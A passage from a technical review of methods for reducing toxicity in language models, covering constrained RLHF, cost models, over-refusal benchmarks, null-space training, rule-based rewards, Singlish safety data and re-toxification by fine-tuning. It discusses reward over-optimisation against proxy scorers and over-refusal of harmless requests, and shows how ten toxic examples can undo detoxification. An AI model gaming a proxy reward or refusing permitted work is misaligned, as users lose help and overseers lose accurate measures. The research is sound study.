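Later evidence is less encouraging. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, tested the constrained method on Alpaca-7B, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the gold reward model and proxy reward models of 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters. The constraint held the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change because the policy was moving among responses that the proxy scored about equally but the gold model scored differently. If a cost model behaves in the same way, a policy can stay at its cost limit throughout training while its actual toxicity rises or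 falls.

The experiment also suggests why. The researchers sorted responses by whether they contained any token that would be very unlikely in the proxy's training data. On responses without such tokens, the proxy agreed with the gold model about which of two responses was better 75.91% of the time. On responses with them, agreement fell to 58.10%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Responses with such tokens became more common as training continued, so the policy was increasingly producing text that the proxy's training data covered poorly.

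Their remedy, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, has the reward model also predict which tokens are likely in its training data. When the policy chooses a token that isn't among them, the algorithm gives it the lowest possible value. In their tests, the gold reward rose steadily and ended higher than with any of the five rival methods. However, the gold reward itself came from a model, and it measured general quality rather than low toxicity.

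Another approach is to change the scorer. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low scores to a policy's best-rated responses while still fitting the human preferences. By analogy, a pessimistic cost model would rate responses as harmful if they were unlike any in its training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also lists early stopping and keeping the policy closer to the reference model as remedies. It concludes that aggressive optimisation against an imperfect proxy inevitably damages true quality once the policy has moved far enough from its starting point.

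### Who graded the results

Over-optimisation is invisible if the scorer that guided training also grades the result. The studies described so far vary a good deal in this respect:

| Method | Scorer in training | Automatic scorer in the test | Human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | Perspective | Perspective | Yes, on 100 prompts from each of two datasets |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | Classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | Perspective, also from Jigsaw | None reported |
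| Safe RLHF | Own cost models | Own cost model and GPT-4 | Yes |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Own cost model | Same cost model | Yes |
| Rectified policy optimisation | Beaver-v1 cost model | Same cost model and GPT-4o | None reported |
| High-confidence RLHF | Own cost model | Same cost model and GPT-4 | None reported |

Hartmann and colleagues describe the same overlap between training and grading more widely. Google, DeepMind and others have used Perspective to filter toxic text out of pretraining data, and researchers then use it to grade the resulting models. If the filter removes harmless text in African-American English, a later test with the same tool won't reveal the loss. Likewise, a classifier trained on Perspective's labels will score well when Perspective grades it, even if the labels are wrong.

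Human judges confirmed an improvement in all three studies that used them, but for Quark and Certifiable Safe RLHF it was much smaller than the improvement in automatic scores. The human and automatic tests differed in other ways, so circular scoring explains only part of each gap. Safe RLHF has the strongest evidence because human labels show a large fall in harmful responses, but those labels cover many kinds of harm and don't give a toxicity rate.

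GPT-4 and similar judges fall in between. Training did not use their scores, so the policy could not learn their particular mistakes. They may still make some of the same errors as the cost model, such as rating a politely worded slur as non-toxic.

A developer who can pay for some human labelling should spend much of it on responses that the classifier did not flag. In the example with 10,000 responses, people might read 300 of the 1,544 flagged ones and find about 33 toxic, which gives a fair estimate for that group. Of 300 unflagged responses, only about one would be toxic. Even if people found none, the true rate among the unflagged could be as high as 1%, or about 85 missed toxic responses. Reading 3,000 without finding any would lower that upper limit to about eight.

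## Losses in helpfulness and fluency

Researchers often describe the drawbacks of making a model safer as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The phrase can refer to four different changes in a model's behaviour, one of which is intended.

| Change | Example | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (intended) | Declining to write a racist leaflet | Share of harmful requests refused |
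| Over-refusal | Declining to explain why a slur offends people | Share of harmless requests refused |
| Weaker general ability | More mistakes in arithmetic | Scores on standard tests |
| Less fluent or varied text | Repeated or stilted phrases | Perplexity, share of distinct word pairs |

A single helpfulness score combines these changes, so a model loses points when it stops advising people who plan to commit murder, even though its developers wanted it to stop.

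Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, counts refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately for a model that answers questions about images. As the limit on harmful answers tightened, the model's refusal rate rose from 40.9% to 53.9% for harmful requests and stayed between 2% and 4% for harmless ones.

### Measuring over-refusal

A test of over-refusal needs harmless requests that look harmful, because few models refuse obviously harmless ones. XSTest, for example, includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. MOSSBench takes the same approach with queries about images.

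The experimenter also has to define a refusal. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, reproduce a prompt from OR-Bench, another over-refusal benchmark. It asks a language model to sort responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without answering the question. A search for phrases like "I'm sorry" would miss many indirect refusals. But the prompt's definition of a direct answer includes any attempt to answer, however inaccurate, so a model could get a perfect over-refusal score even if all its answers were wrong.

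The measured rate of over-refusal depends even more on the choice of prompts. When Han instructed an untrained model to decline harmful requests, it refused 25% of 100 harmless MOSSBench queries but only 7.3% of a pool of 400 harmless queries. If the pool includes those 100 MOSSBench queries, they account for 25 of its about 29 refusals. Adding queries that a model rarely refuses can therefore greatly lower the measured rate.

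### Do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict?

The argument that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict assumes that the most helpful answer to a harmful request is also the most harmful, and that models can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Under these assumptions, a more cautious model also refuses more legitimate questions, which is the trade-off that Niu and colleagues describe. A model that could tell the requests apart could avoid this by refusing only the harmful ones.

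Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that safety and helpfulness are compatible in language models. They fine-tuned Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B model on the Safe RLHF data and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each resulting model with the original.

| Training | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average reward | Average cost |
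|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on helpfulness alone | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| Preference-based constraint inference | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

PPO won 60.7% of the harmlessness comparisons, although its reward did not measure harm. Safe RLHF improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, as it had in Dai and colleagues' Elo ratings. Li and colleagues contrast this with robotics, where faster robots also tend to collide more often.

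In the table, Safe RLHF earned a higher reward than PPO, although PPO was trained to maximise reward alone. Adding a constraint can't raise the optimum of the original objective, so the PPO run may have stopped well short of it. The KL penalty could also explain the result. If safer answers also tend to be more helpful, penalising harm pushes the policy in the same direction as the reward, and the two together move it further from the reference model against the KL penalty. In either case, the gap in helpfulness doesn't show that constraints generally make models more helpful.

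Niu and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result with data from the same project. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training, using DPO on helpfulness rankings alone. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 7.5% to 57.3% on HarmBench and from 34.2% to 89.1% on SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests. The helpfulness rankings probably taught the model to comply rather than refuse. Li and colleagues started from a model that had little safety training to lose.

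The same training barely changed Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, whose rate on HarmBench went from 13.8% to 14.7%. But DPO on safety labels also didn't make that model safer on HarmBench, so the Qwen runs are weak evidence either way.

Whether helpfulness and harmlessness appear to conflict also depends on the mix of test prompts. Suppose a model trained for helpfulness gives the more harmless answer in 70% of comparisons on ordinary questions, because it has become clearer and more polite, but in only 30% on harmful requests, because it complies more often. If 30% of the test prompts are harmful requests, its overall win rate on harmlessness is 58%, and the two aims appear to agree. If 70% are harmful requests, the same model's win rate is 42%, and the aims appear to conflict.

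Removing toxicity, in the narrow sense of offensive language, should reduce helpfulness less than removing other harmful content does. Cutting an insult from an answer about tax returns rarely makes the answer less useful, whereas cutting the instructions from a burglary guide removes all its content. Removing offensive language does reduce helpfulness when a user has a good reason to need it, such as a novelist writing a bigot's dialogue or a moderator compiling a list of slurs.

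### A cost model with a dead zone

The third method in the table, preference-based constraint inference, changes how the cost model learns. Li and colleagues argue that a cost model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks outcomes well but underestimates the cost of the worst ones. The average predicted cost can then meet the limit even when the true average exceeds it.

Their remedy is a margin, which they call a dead zone. Where Safe RLHF's classification loss pushes the cost $c$ of a harmful response above zero, theirs pushes it above a positive number $\delta$:

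$$-\log \sigma(c) \quad\text{becomes}\quad -\log \sigma(c - \delta) .$$

With $\delta = 1$, a harmful response with a cost of 0.5 has a loss of 0.97 instead of 0.47, so training raises its cost further. When the limit is on average cost, the policy then needs more very safe responses to offset each harmful one. A second new term favors a wider spread in the cost model's scores, because the policy learns little from nearly identical scores.

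Most of the evidence comes from robot simulations, where the true costs are known. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the average true cost was 27.0 with the standard cost model and 18.5 with the new one. Adding a margin of 2 lowered it to 16.5, but the robot also earned less reward, so a margin that is too wide makes the policy overcautious.

Li and colleagues call their language experiment preliminary. Gemini judged the new method more harmless than Safe RLHF, 82.1% to 76.5%, but the two methods had almost the same average cost. Neither the harmlessness figures nor the cost scores measure over-refusal.

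### Perplexity and variety

Chaudhary and colleagues measured how risk-averse RLHF, which concentrates training on the worst-scoring responses, affects a model's ability to predict ordinary text. They calculated each model's perplexity on a fixed set of positive film reviews. A perplexity of 44 means that predicting each next word was about as hard for the model as choosing among 44 equally likely words.

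For the smallest GPT-2, perplexity was 44.0 before training and 39.6 after fine-tuning on positive reviews. Ordinary RLHF then raised it to 44.3, and risk-averse RLHF raised it to 47.4. The risk-averse model therefore gave each word in the reviews about 6.5% less probability on average than the ordinary RLHF model. The difference of 3.1 in perplexity is several times the standard deviations over three training runs (0.4 and 0.9). With the larger GPT-J, perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0, but in a single run.

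In this test the trained model scores text written by people, whereas in the GPT-2 Large comparison a larger model scored text written by the trained model. The rise shows that the trained model's predictions moved away from the way reviewers write, which may or may not make its own reviews worse. Variety barely changed, with the measure of distinct word pairs at 0.966 for both methods on film reviews and 0.956 for both on RealToxicityPrompts.

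Perplexity also depended on the risk level. The reward here is for positive sentiment.

| Responses kept for training | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 40% | 1.57 | 46.3 |
| Worst 30% | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| Worst 20% | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Going from 40% to 30% raised the reward by 0.17, while going from 30% to 20% added only 0.02. Perplexity rose by a little over 1 each time, which is close to the variation between training runs, so the trend is suggestive at best. The perplexity figures are also for sentiment, because Chaudhary and colleagues report none for their toxicity tasks.

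### Protecting general ability

Safety training can reduce a model's general ability, a loss developers call the alignment tax. The standard protection is the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a reference model but also preserves that model's harmful behaviour. Niu and colleagues propose a more selective protection, null-space constrained policy optimisation, which removes the part of each update that would change how the model processes general tasks.

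Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that a layer receives while the model works on general tasks. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$ and $\Delta K = 0$, then

$$(W + \Delta)K = WK ,$$

and the layer's output on those tasks stays the same.

For example, suppose a layer's inputs consist of two numbers, and general tasks only produce inputs of the form $(k, 0)$. Safety training would change the two weights by −0.3 and +0.5. The first change would alter the output on general tasks, so the method sets it to zero and keeps the second. An input of $(0.6, 0.8)$ from a harmful request then produces an output that is 0.4 higher, while the output on general tasks stays the same.

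Real inputs have thousands of dimensions and use nearly all of them to some extent. Niu and colleagues ran the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming to find the directions in which the inputs hardly vary, and allowed updates only in those directions. They trained the model using GRPO without a KL penalty, with rewards from Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier.

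The table compares the result with the starting models and with Safe RLHF. The first two columns show the share of harmful answers. MATH consists of competition problems, and AlpacaEval gives the share of ordinary instructions on which a judge prefers the model's answer to a weak older model's.

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.5% | 34.2% | 27.6% | 96.2% |
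| With Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 44.8% | 13.2% | 52.6% |
| With null-space training | 0.2% | 16.8% | 27.1% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 13.8% | 41.9% | 74.8% | 94.4% |
| With Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 44.6% | 57.0% |
| With null-space training | 0.5% | 19.5% | 75.1% | 94.3% |

Null-space training made both models much safer and left their performance in mathematics almost unchanged. Llama's 2.9-point drop on AlpacaEval is the largest loss in the table.

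In Niu and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF made the models worse at mathematics and, in three of the four safety comparisons, less safe. These results are a poor guide to what the method can do, because Niu and colleagues used the official code's settings, which Dai and colleagues had designed for a much weaker starting model. Those settings may not suit a modern chat model.

A comparison with plain GRPO is more informative because the methods differ in fewer ways. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but damaged their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved that ability but removed much of the safety gain. Null-space training kept most of the ability and most of the safety gain, and each training step took about a fifth less time than a step of GRPO with the penalty.

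The method still involves a trade-off between general ability and safety. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved and safety declined, because protecting more directions leaves fewer for safety training to use. Developers also have to choose which abilities to protect. The 1,000 examples cover common sense, mathematics and code, so none specifically protects the model's ability to answer a question about slurs calmly. None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison tests for over-refusal.

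Null-space training also has no threshold for harm. It reduces harm as far as possible while limiting damage to the model's other abilities, whereas safe reinforcement learning usually maximizes helpfulness while keeping harm below a threshold.

### Why a limit on harm allows universal refusal

A model that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" is never toxic, and a sensible cost model gives each of these refusals a negative cost. An ordinary cost constraint therefore doesn't rule this model out, whether the constraint limits the average cost, the cost of each response or the cost of the worst outputs.

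In principle, the reward discourages needless refusals, since training seeks the most helpful policy within the toxicity limit. This works only if the training prompts include enough harmless requests. Suppose that refusing a harmless request lowers the reward by 2 points and refusing a harmful one doesn't change it. If 95 of every 100 training prompts are harmful, a policy that refuses everything lowers its average reward by only 0.1 points, so training does little to teach it to tell the two kinds of request apart. If 95 of every 100 requests from real users are harmless, the same policy lowers the average by 1.9 points.

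### A second limit, on refusals

Han adds a separate limit for refusals. Let $p_h$ be the probability, according to a scorer, that a response gives real help with a harmful request, and $p_r$ the probability that it refuses or deflects. Training maximises the reward subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[p_h] \le 0.10 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[p_r] \le 0.10 ,$$

where the first average runs over harmful prompts and the second over harmless ones. Each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier. On harmful prompts the reward is $1 - p_h$. On harmless prompts it is a weighted sum that gives 65% of the weight to answering usefully and 35% to not refusing.

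The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads text and images, and the scorer was a general-purpose model with 4 billion parameters. Han trained the policy with GRPO on 120 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The results below are averages over three runs that normalise reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO. A language model not used in the reward judged the answers to about 1,000 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones.

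| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Final multiplier on harm | Final multiplier on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% | – | – |
| Two limits, raw scores | 7.6% | 2.7% | 2.10 | 2.42 |
| Two limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% | 1.92 | 0.00 |

The raw scores failed because the scorer overestimated refusals. On harmless training prompts, its average refusal probability was 18%, while the labelled rate was 2%. To bring the measured rate down to 10%, the policy would have needed an impossible true rate of about −6%. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising and pushed the policy to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm.

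Han corrected this by fitting a curve to about 200 labelled responses for each question put to the scorer. The curve converts raw scores into realistic rates without changing their order. The constraints and penalties use the corrected scores, but the reward uses the raw ones because the curve would give some different responses identical scores.

Harmful answers then fell to 4.8%. The safety instruction without training had achieved nearly the same rate, 5.0%, but had made the model refuse 25% of the harmless requests instead of 4%.

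The second limit had no effect by the end of training, when its multiplier was zero because refusals were well below 10%. The reward, which favours useful answers to harmless prompts, more likely kept over-refusal low. Refusals of harmless requests still rose from 1.3% to 4.0%, which a 10% limit does not prevent. A proper test would set a lower limit, such as 2%, and check whether the policy could meet it without giving more harmful answers. Han's summary figure of at most 2% over-refusal comes from the easier pool of 400 queries.

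A second limit, on how often the model refuses harmless requests, rules out universal refusal but can't improve the model's judgement. Suppose the model can't tell the harmful requests in a group from the harmless ones. If it answers a share $a$ of the group, it helps with a share $a$ of the harmful requests and refuses a share $1-a$ of the harmless ones. The two rates add to 100%, so no policy can keep both below 10%, and both multipliers will rise until they reach their caps. The developer at least learns that the limits are incompatible. Relaxing one of them then means deciding which users should be worse off.

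The limit on refusals also requires someone to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless first. A vague answer that neither refuses nor helps would satisfy both this limit and the limit on harm, so the reward still has to discourage such answers. Han measures harm as actionable help, so a rude answer to a harmless question would also satisfy both limits.

### Rule-based rewards and safe completions

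OpenAI used the reward to address over-refusal. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues first specify how the model should respond to each kind of request. It should comply with harmless requests, briefly decline seriously harmful ones, and respond with sympathy to someone who mentions self-harm.

They break each kind of response down into simple statements, such as "the response contains a refusal" or "the response is judgemental". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

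$$R = r + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i ,$$

where $r$ is the ordinary helpfulness reward. A refusal can thus earn points on a harmful request and lose them on a harmless one. The trainers fit the weights $w_i$ on a small set of example responses, so that ideal responses receive a higher total than flawed ones. They then keep the weights fixed during PPO, which makes this a fixed-penalty method with no limit on either kind of error.

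Mu and colleagues combined safety and over-refusal in an F1 score, which is high only if a model does well on both. A model trained with rule-based rewards scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety labels, which lost points mainly through over-refusal.

OpenAI later trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer that stays within the company's safety policy, rather than to choose between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls this approach safe completions and describes its reward, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1.

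Suppose a user asks for a list of slurs for a moderation filter. A hateful rant has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 even if it includes a complete list. A bare refusal has a safety score of 1 but a helpfulness score of 0.1, so its reward is 0.1. An answer that explains how such filters work and where moderators can find maintained lists might score 1 for safety and 0.7 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.7. Refusing every request is therefore a poor strategy, even for sensitive prompts.

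OpenAI reports that this training made its models safer and more helpful. It found the clearest safety gains on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and the remaining failures were less severe. But because the two scores are multiplied, a model can still trade some safety for helpfulness. A fuller answer to the moderator that scored 0.8 for safety and 1 for helpfulness would earn 0.8, more than the perfectly safe answer, so a developer who wants a firm limit on harm would still have to add one.

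## Whether the reductions carry over to new prompts, languages and models

A cost constraint limits the average cost over a particular set of prompts. A developer can measure that average and put a confidence bound on it, but the result applies only to prompts from the same source. Users may send a different mix of prompts, write in another language, or fine-tune an open model on their own data.

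### When the mix of prompts changes

Suppose that a model's average cost is −4 on ordinary prompts and +6 on provoking ones, such as requests for insults, and that the limit is zero. If a share $p$ of the prompts are provoking, the average cost is

$$-4(1-p) + 6p = 10p - 4 .$$

When 10% of training prompts are provoking, the average is −3, well within the limit. If users later learn to goad the chatbot and half of all prompts become provoking, the average rises to +1, which exceeds the limit even though the model's parameters haven't changed. The average crosses the limit when provoking prompts reach 40%.

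One remedy is to set a separate limit for each group of prompts. If the average cost is at or below zero on both ordinary and provoking prompts, it is also at or below zero for every mix of the two. But each group needs its own test sample, so if checking one group takes 3,000 clean responses, checking 20 groups takes 60,000. The limits also cover only the groups that the developer thought of.

In the more general approach of *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the trainer defines a set of objectives that might apply after deployment, and the algorithm looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. Ordinary constrained training is a special case in which only the Lagrange multiplier varies. A trainer could also let the weight on provoking prompts vary between 10% and 50%. In the example, the worst case would be 50%, so training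 would have to bring down the average of +1.

The trainer still has to choose the range in advance. To test their method on a language model, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-70M on 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF project and tracked the training objective, which decreased as their theory predicts. This supports their claim that the algorithm converges, but it doesn't show that the model stays safe when the prompts change.

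### Unfamiliar harmful requests

A new kind of prompt is a harder problem than a new mix of familiar ones, because the model's cost on it is unknown. Chittepu and colleagues studied this with RAD, the method that compares whole distributions of cost. They trained their models on BeaverTails prompts and tested them on HarmBench, which they had not used to train any model or to choose between versions. GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and picked the less harmful one.

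Safe RLHF's answers were less harmful than the starting model's in 68.1% of comparisons and more harmful in 11.5%. The RAD versions won 67% to 77% of their comparisons with the same starting model. The reductions from constrained training therefore carried over to harmful requests from another source.

The table compares each version of RAD with Safe RLHF. The versions are named after how they weight the sorted costs. "Familiar" prompts are held-out prompts from BeaverTails, on which 93% of Safe RLHF's answers were safe.

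| RAD weighting | Safe answers, familiar prompts | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: tie | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| Single rank | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |
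| Power | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |

Five of the seven versions won more comparisons than they lost, by 4 to 10 percentage points. Only the power weighting's lead is much larger than the variation between the three training runs. Results on familiar prompts also predicted results on HarmBench poorly. The single-rank version gave the fewest safe answers on familiar prompts and the CVaR version gave the most, yet the single-rank version's lead over Safe RLHF on HarmBench was about twice as large as the CVaR version's. But single-rank results varied a lot between runs, so this reversal may be partly due to chance.

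Win rates don't show how often a model answers harmfully, because the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. They also don't show whether the average cost on HarmBench stayed within the limit of −10 used in Safe RLHF training.

The starting model also matters. Chittepu and colleagues started from a model with no separate safety training. Niu and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to a model that already had such training, and it became more harmful on HarmBench, perhaps because the settings were unsuitable. A gain over a model with weak safety training may therefore not carry over to one with stronger training. People who search for prompts that defeat safety training pose a harder test than any fixed benchmark.

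### Learning a new rule from examples

If circumstances change, a developer may need to change the cost function as well as the policy. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes learning cost functions from examples of good and bad behaviour. In one of the bad examples, a chatbot gives Berlin as the capital of France and calls the user an idiot. A learning algorithm would need more examples to determine whether the mistake, the insult or both made this answer bad.

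Their experiments, however, involve navigation, not conversation. An agent moves through a grid of 25 rooms by reading a sentence that gives its position and choosing a direction. It must reach the opposite corner without entering a danger zone. A second danger zone appears after 100 rounds of training.

The agent learns how likely each move is to enter a danger zone from sample routes, some that avoided the zones and some that entered them. It then subtracts half of this probability from its reward, so the experiment uses a fixed penalty rather than a limit. Chua and colleagues tested a simple agent that stores one value for each move in each room, and another based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The table gives averages over ten trials.

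| Agent | Safe arrivals before the change | Violations per attempt before | Safe arrivals after | Violations per attempt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no constraint | 16.1% | 1.76 | 18.9% | 2.59 |
| Simple, learned constraint | 20.5% | 0.83 | 23.1% | 1.52 |
| Simple, hand-written constraint | 21.4% | 1.10 | 21.2% | 1.86 |
| DistilBERT, no constraint | 29.6% | 1.34 | 28.9% | 2.18 |
| DistilBERT, learned constraint | 20.0% | 0.00 | 20.0% | 0.00 |
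| DistilBERT, hand-written constraint | 90.0% | 0.08 | 90.0% | 0.04 |

After the second danger zone appeared, the simple agent with a learned constraint had about 40% fewer violations than the one without, but its own violations had nearly doubled. It had also continued training on new sample routes that accounted for the second zone, so the experiment doesn't test whether a learned rule transfers without new examples.

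With DistilBERT, the learned constraint led to no violations, but the agent seldom reached its goal. Its success rate averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 40%, as it would if the agent always succeeded in two trials and never in the other eight. An agent can avoid violations by staying in its corner, just as a chatbot can avoid toxicity by refusing every request. The hand-written rule worked far better with DistilBERT: the agent arrived safely 90% of the time, with very few violations.

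### Singlish and other languages

The best evidence here on new languages comes from preference training and imitation, which set no limit on toxicity. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) studied Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They started with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted for Southeast Asian languages but without explicit safety training.

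They built prompts from posts on Singaporean forums and had GPT-4o write refusals to the unsafe ones. They then trained the model to imitate safe answers, including these refusals. Some versions were trained further with DPO or with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which doesn't need pairs because it learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Each version was trained on 25,000 examples.

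The test used 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe Singlish prompts. LionGuard, a classifier built for Singlish, scored toxicity, and a second classifier combined with phrase matching detected refusals. The last column shows results on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. A separate classifier scored the responses to these statements.

| Training | Toxic responses, unsafe Singlish prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | Toxic responses, ToxiGen |
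|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% | 19.5% |
| Imitation | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Imitation, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% | 5.5% |
| DPO alone | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% | 6.1% |

In Lim and colleagues' results, the best model's measured rate of Singlish toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. Their abstract claims a 99% reduction, but that figure seems to come from the refusal rate, which reached 99.6%.

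If the model refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts and 8.7% of its responses were toxic, at least 8.3% of the responses must have counted as both refusals and toxic. Nearly all the responses that LionGuard flagged were therefore refusals. Some may have repeated offensive words while objecting to them, since GPT-4o had a list of harmful Singlish terms when it wrote the training refusals. In that case, the real reduction is larger than 83%. But a reply that begins "I cannot" and then insults someone would also count as both, and the data don't show how many of the flagged refusals were actually toxic.

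Training only on unsafe prompts can make a model refuse safe ones, as the DPO results show. DPO needs pairs of responses, and Lim and colleagues had pairs only for unsafe prompts, where the better response was always a refusal. The model trained with DPO alone refused 69.4% of safe prompts. KTO did much better because it could also learn from single good answers to safe prompts. When KTO was trained only on unsafe prompts, the model refused 30.6% of safe ones.

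The reduction carried over from Singlish to standard English: on ToxiGen, the toxicity rate of the version trained with imitation and KTO fell by 70%. Most developers need transfer in the other direction, because they have plenty of English training data and little in other languages. Llama 3 8B, whose fine-tuning data was about 97% English, gave toxic responses to 47.0% of the unsafe Singlish prompts, almost as many as SEA-Lion. If this was the chat version of Llama, its English safety training helped very little, even though Singlish is closely related to English.

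Lim and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies, by Shen and colleagues and by Yong and colleagues, as evidence that a model's safety training is easier to get around in languages other than English. Shen and colleagues compared imitation with PPO, using English preference data that they had translated by machine. Lim and colleagues preferred original Singlish posts because machine translation may miss mixed-language and culturally specific expressions.

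With a cost constraint, the cost model also has to understand the new language. Perspective barely reacted to an abusive Hindi word, so a model could use that word in every response and still meet a limit on responses that score 0.5 or more.

### Removing toxic features or bypassing them

Anyone who downloads an open model can fine-tune it again. Whether the toxicity returns depends partly on what the first round of training changed inside the network. Lee, Bai and colleagues found in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that DPO leaves the features that produce toxic words in place and teaches the model to bypass them.

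A simplified neuron shows how a bypass works. The neuron multiplies each number in the network's current internal state by the matching number in a list called its key, then sums the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron multiplies a second list, its value, by that sum and adds the result to the state. Suppose the value makes insults more likely, the key is (1, −1), and an abusive prompt produces the state (2, 1). The sum is 2 − 1 = 1, so the neuron adds its value to the state and makes an insult more likely.

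Suppose training shifts the state to (1, 1.5). The product becomes −0.5, so the neuron is inactive. Its key and value haven't changed, so any later training that cancels the shift will make the neuron active again.

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, try to remove the features instead. Their method, REPO (a different method from Peng and colleagues' RePO), uses pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of the same prompt. Training has two parts:

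1. On non-toxic continuations, a KL penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original model at every token.
2. A small second network, the discriminator, reads the model's internal state at each token and learns to tell whether the continuation is toxic. The language model trains at the same time to make the two kinds indistinguishable.

If the model's state is the same after a toxic word as after a harmless one, the model has no basis for continuing with toxic text. On the smallest GPT-2, REPO lowered the average Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts from 0.51 to 0.19, while perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed. Checking each token separately also helped. When the researchers averaged the states over several tokens before passing them to the discriminator, the changes spread to harmless words and the results got worse.

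Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to bring the toxicity back in three ways: fine-tuning each model on ten toxic examples, fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmless ones, and cancelling the average shift that detoxification had caused in its internal states, without changing its parameters. The figures are average toxicity scores on RealToxicityPrompts, where GPT-2 Medium scored 0.513 and Gemma 2B scored 0.486 before detoxification.

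| Model and method | After detoxification | After 10 toxic examples | After 1,000 harmless examples | With the shift cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.315 |
| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.248 |
| Gemma 2B, REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.217 |

Training on ten toxic examples undid 46% of DPO's reduction in toxicity on GPT-2 Medium and 29% of REPO's. On Gemma, it undid about 25% and 15%, respectively. REPO's reductions were more durable on both models. Some of the renewed toxicity may be newly learned, since even a model that had never seen abuse could learn it from abusive examples.

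For DPO on Gemma, the figures after toxic examples are identical to those after harmless examples. This is also true on the researchers' other dataset, so one set of figures may be a copying error.

Cancelling the shift is the most direct test of the bypass explanation, and the results are mixed. On GPT-2 Medium, toxicity rose by about 0.10 with REPO and 0.09 with DPO, so REPO was no better at preventing toxicity from returning this way. On Gemma, neither score rose by more than 0.004. If DPO bypasses toxic features in Gemma, it must use something more complicated than one average shift in each layer.

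### Does this apply to PPO with a cost?

The comparison included DPO and three other methods besides REPO, but neither PPO nor a cost constraint. Theory gives some reason to expect a similar result. With a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the reference model's probabilities according to reward and cost alone. Two toxic responses to the same prompt with equal rewards and equal costs therefore get the same weight, and the ratio between their probabilities stays as it was:

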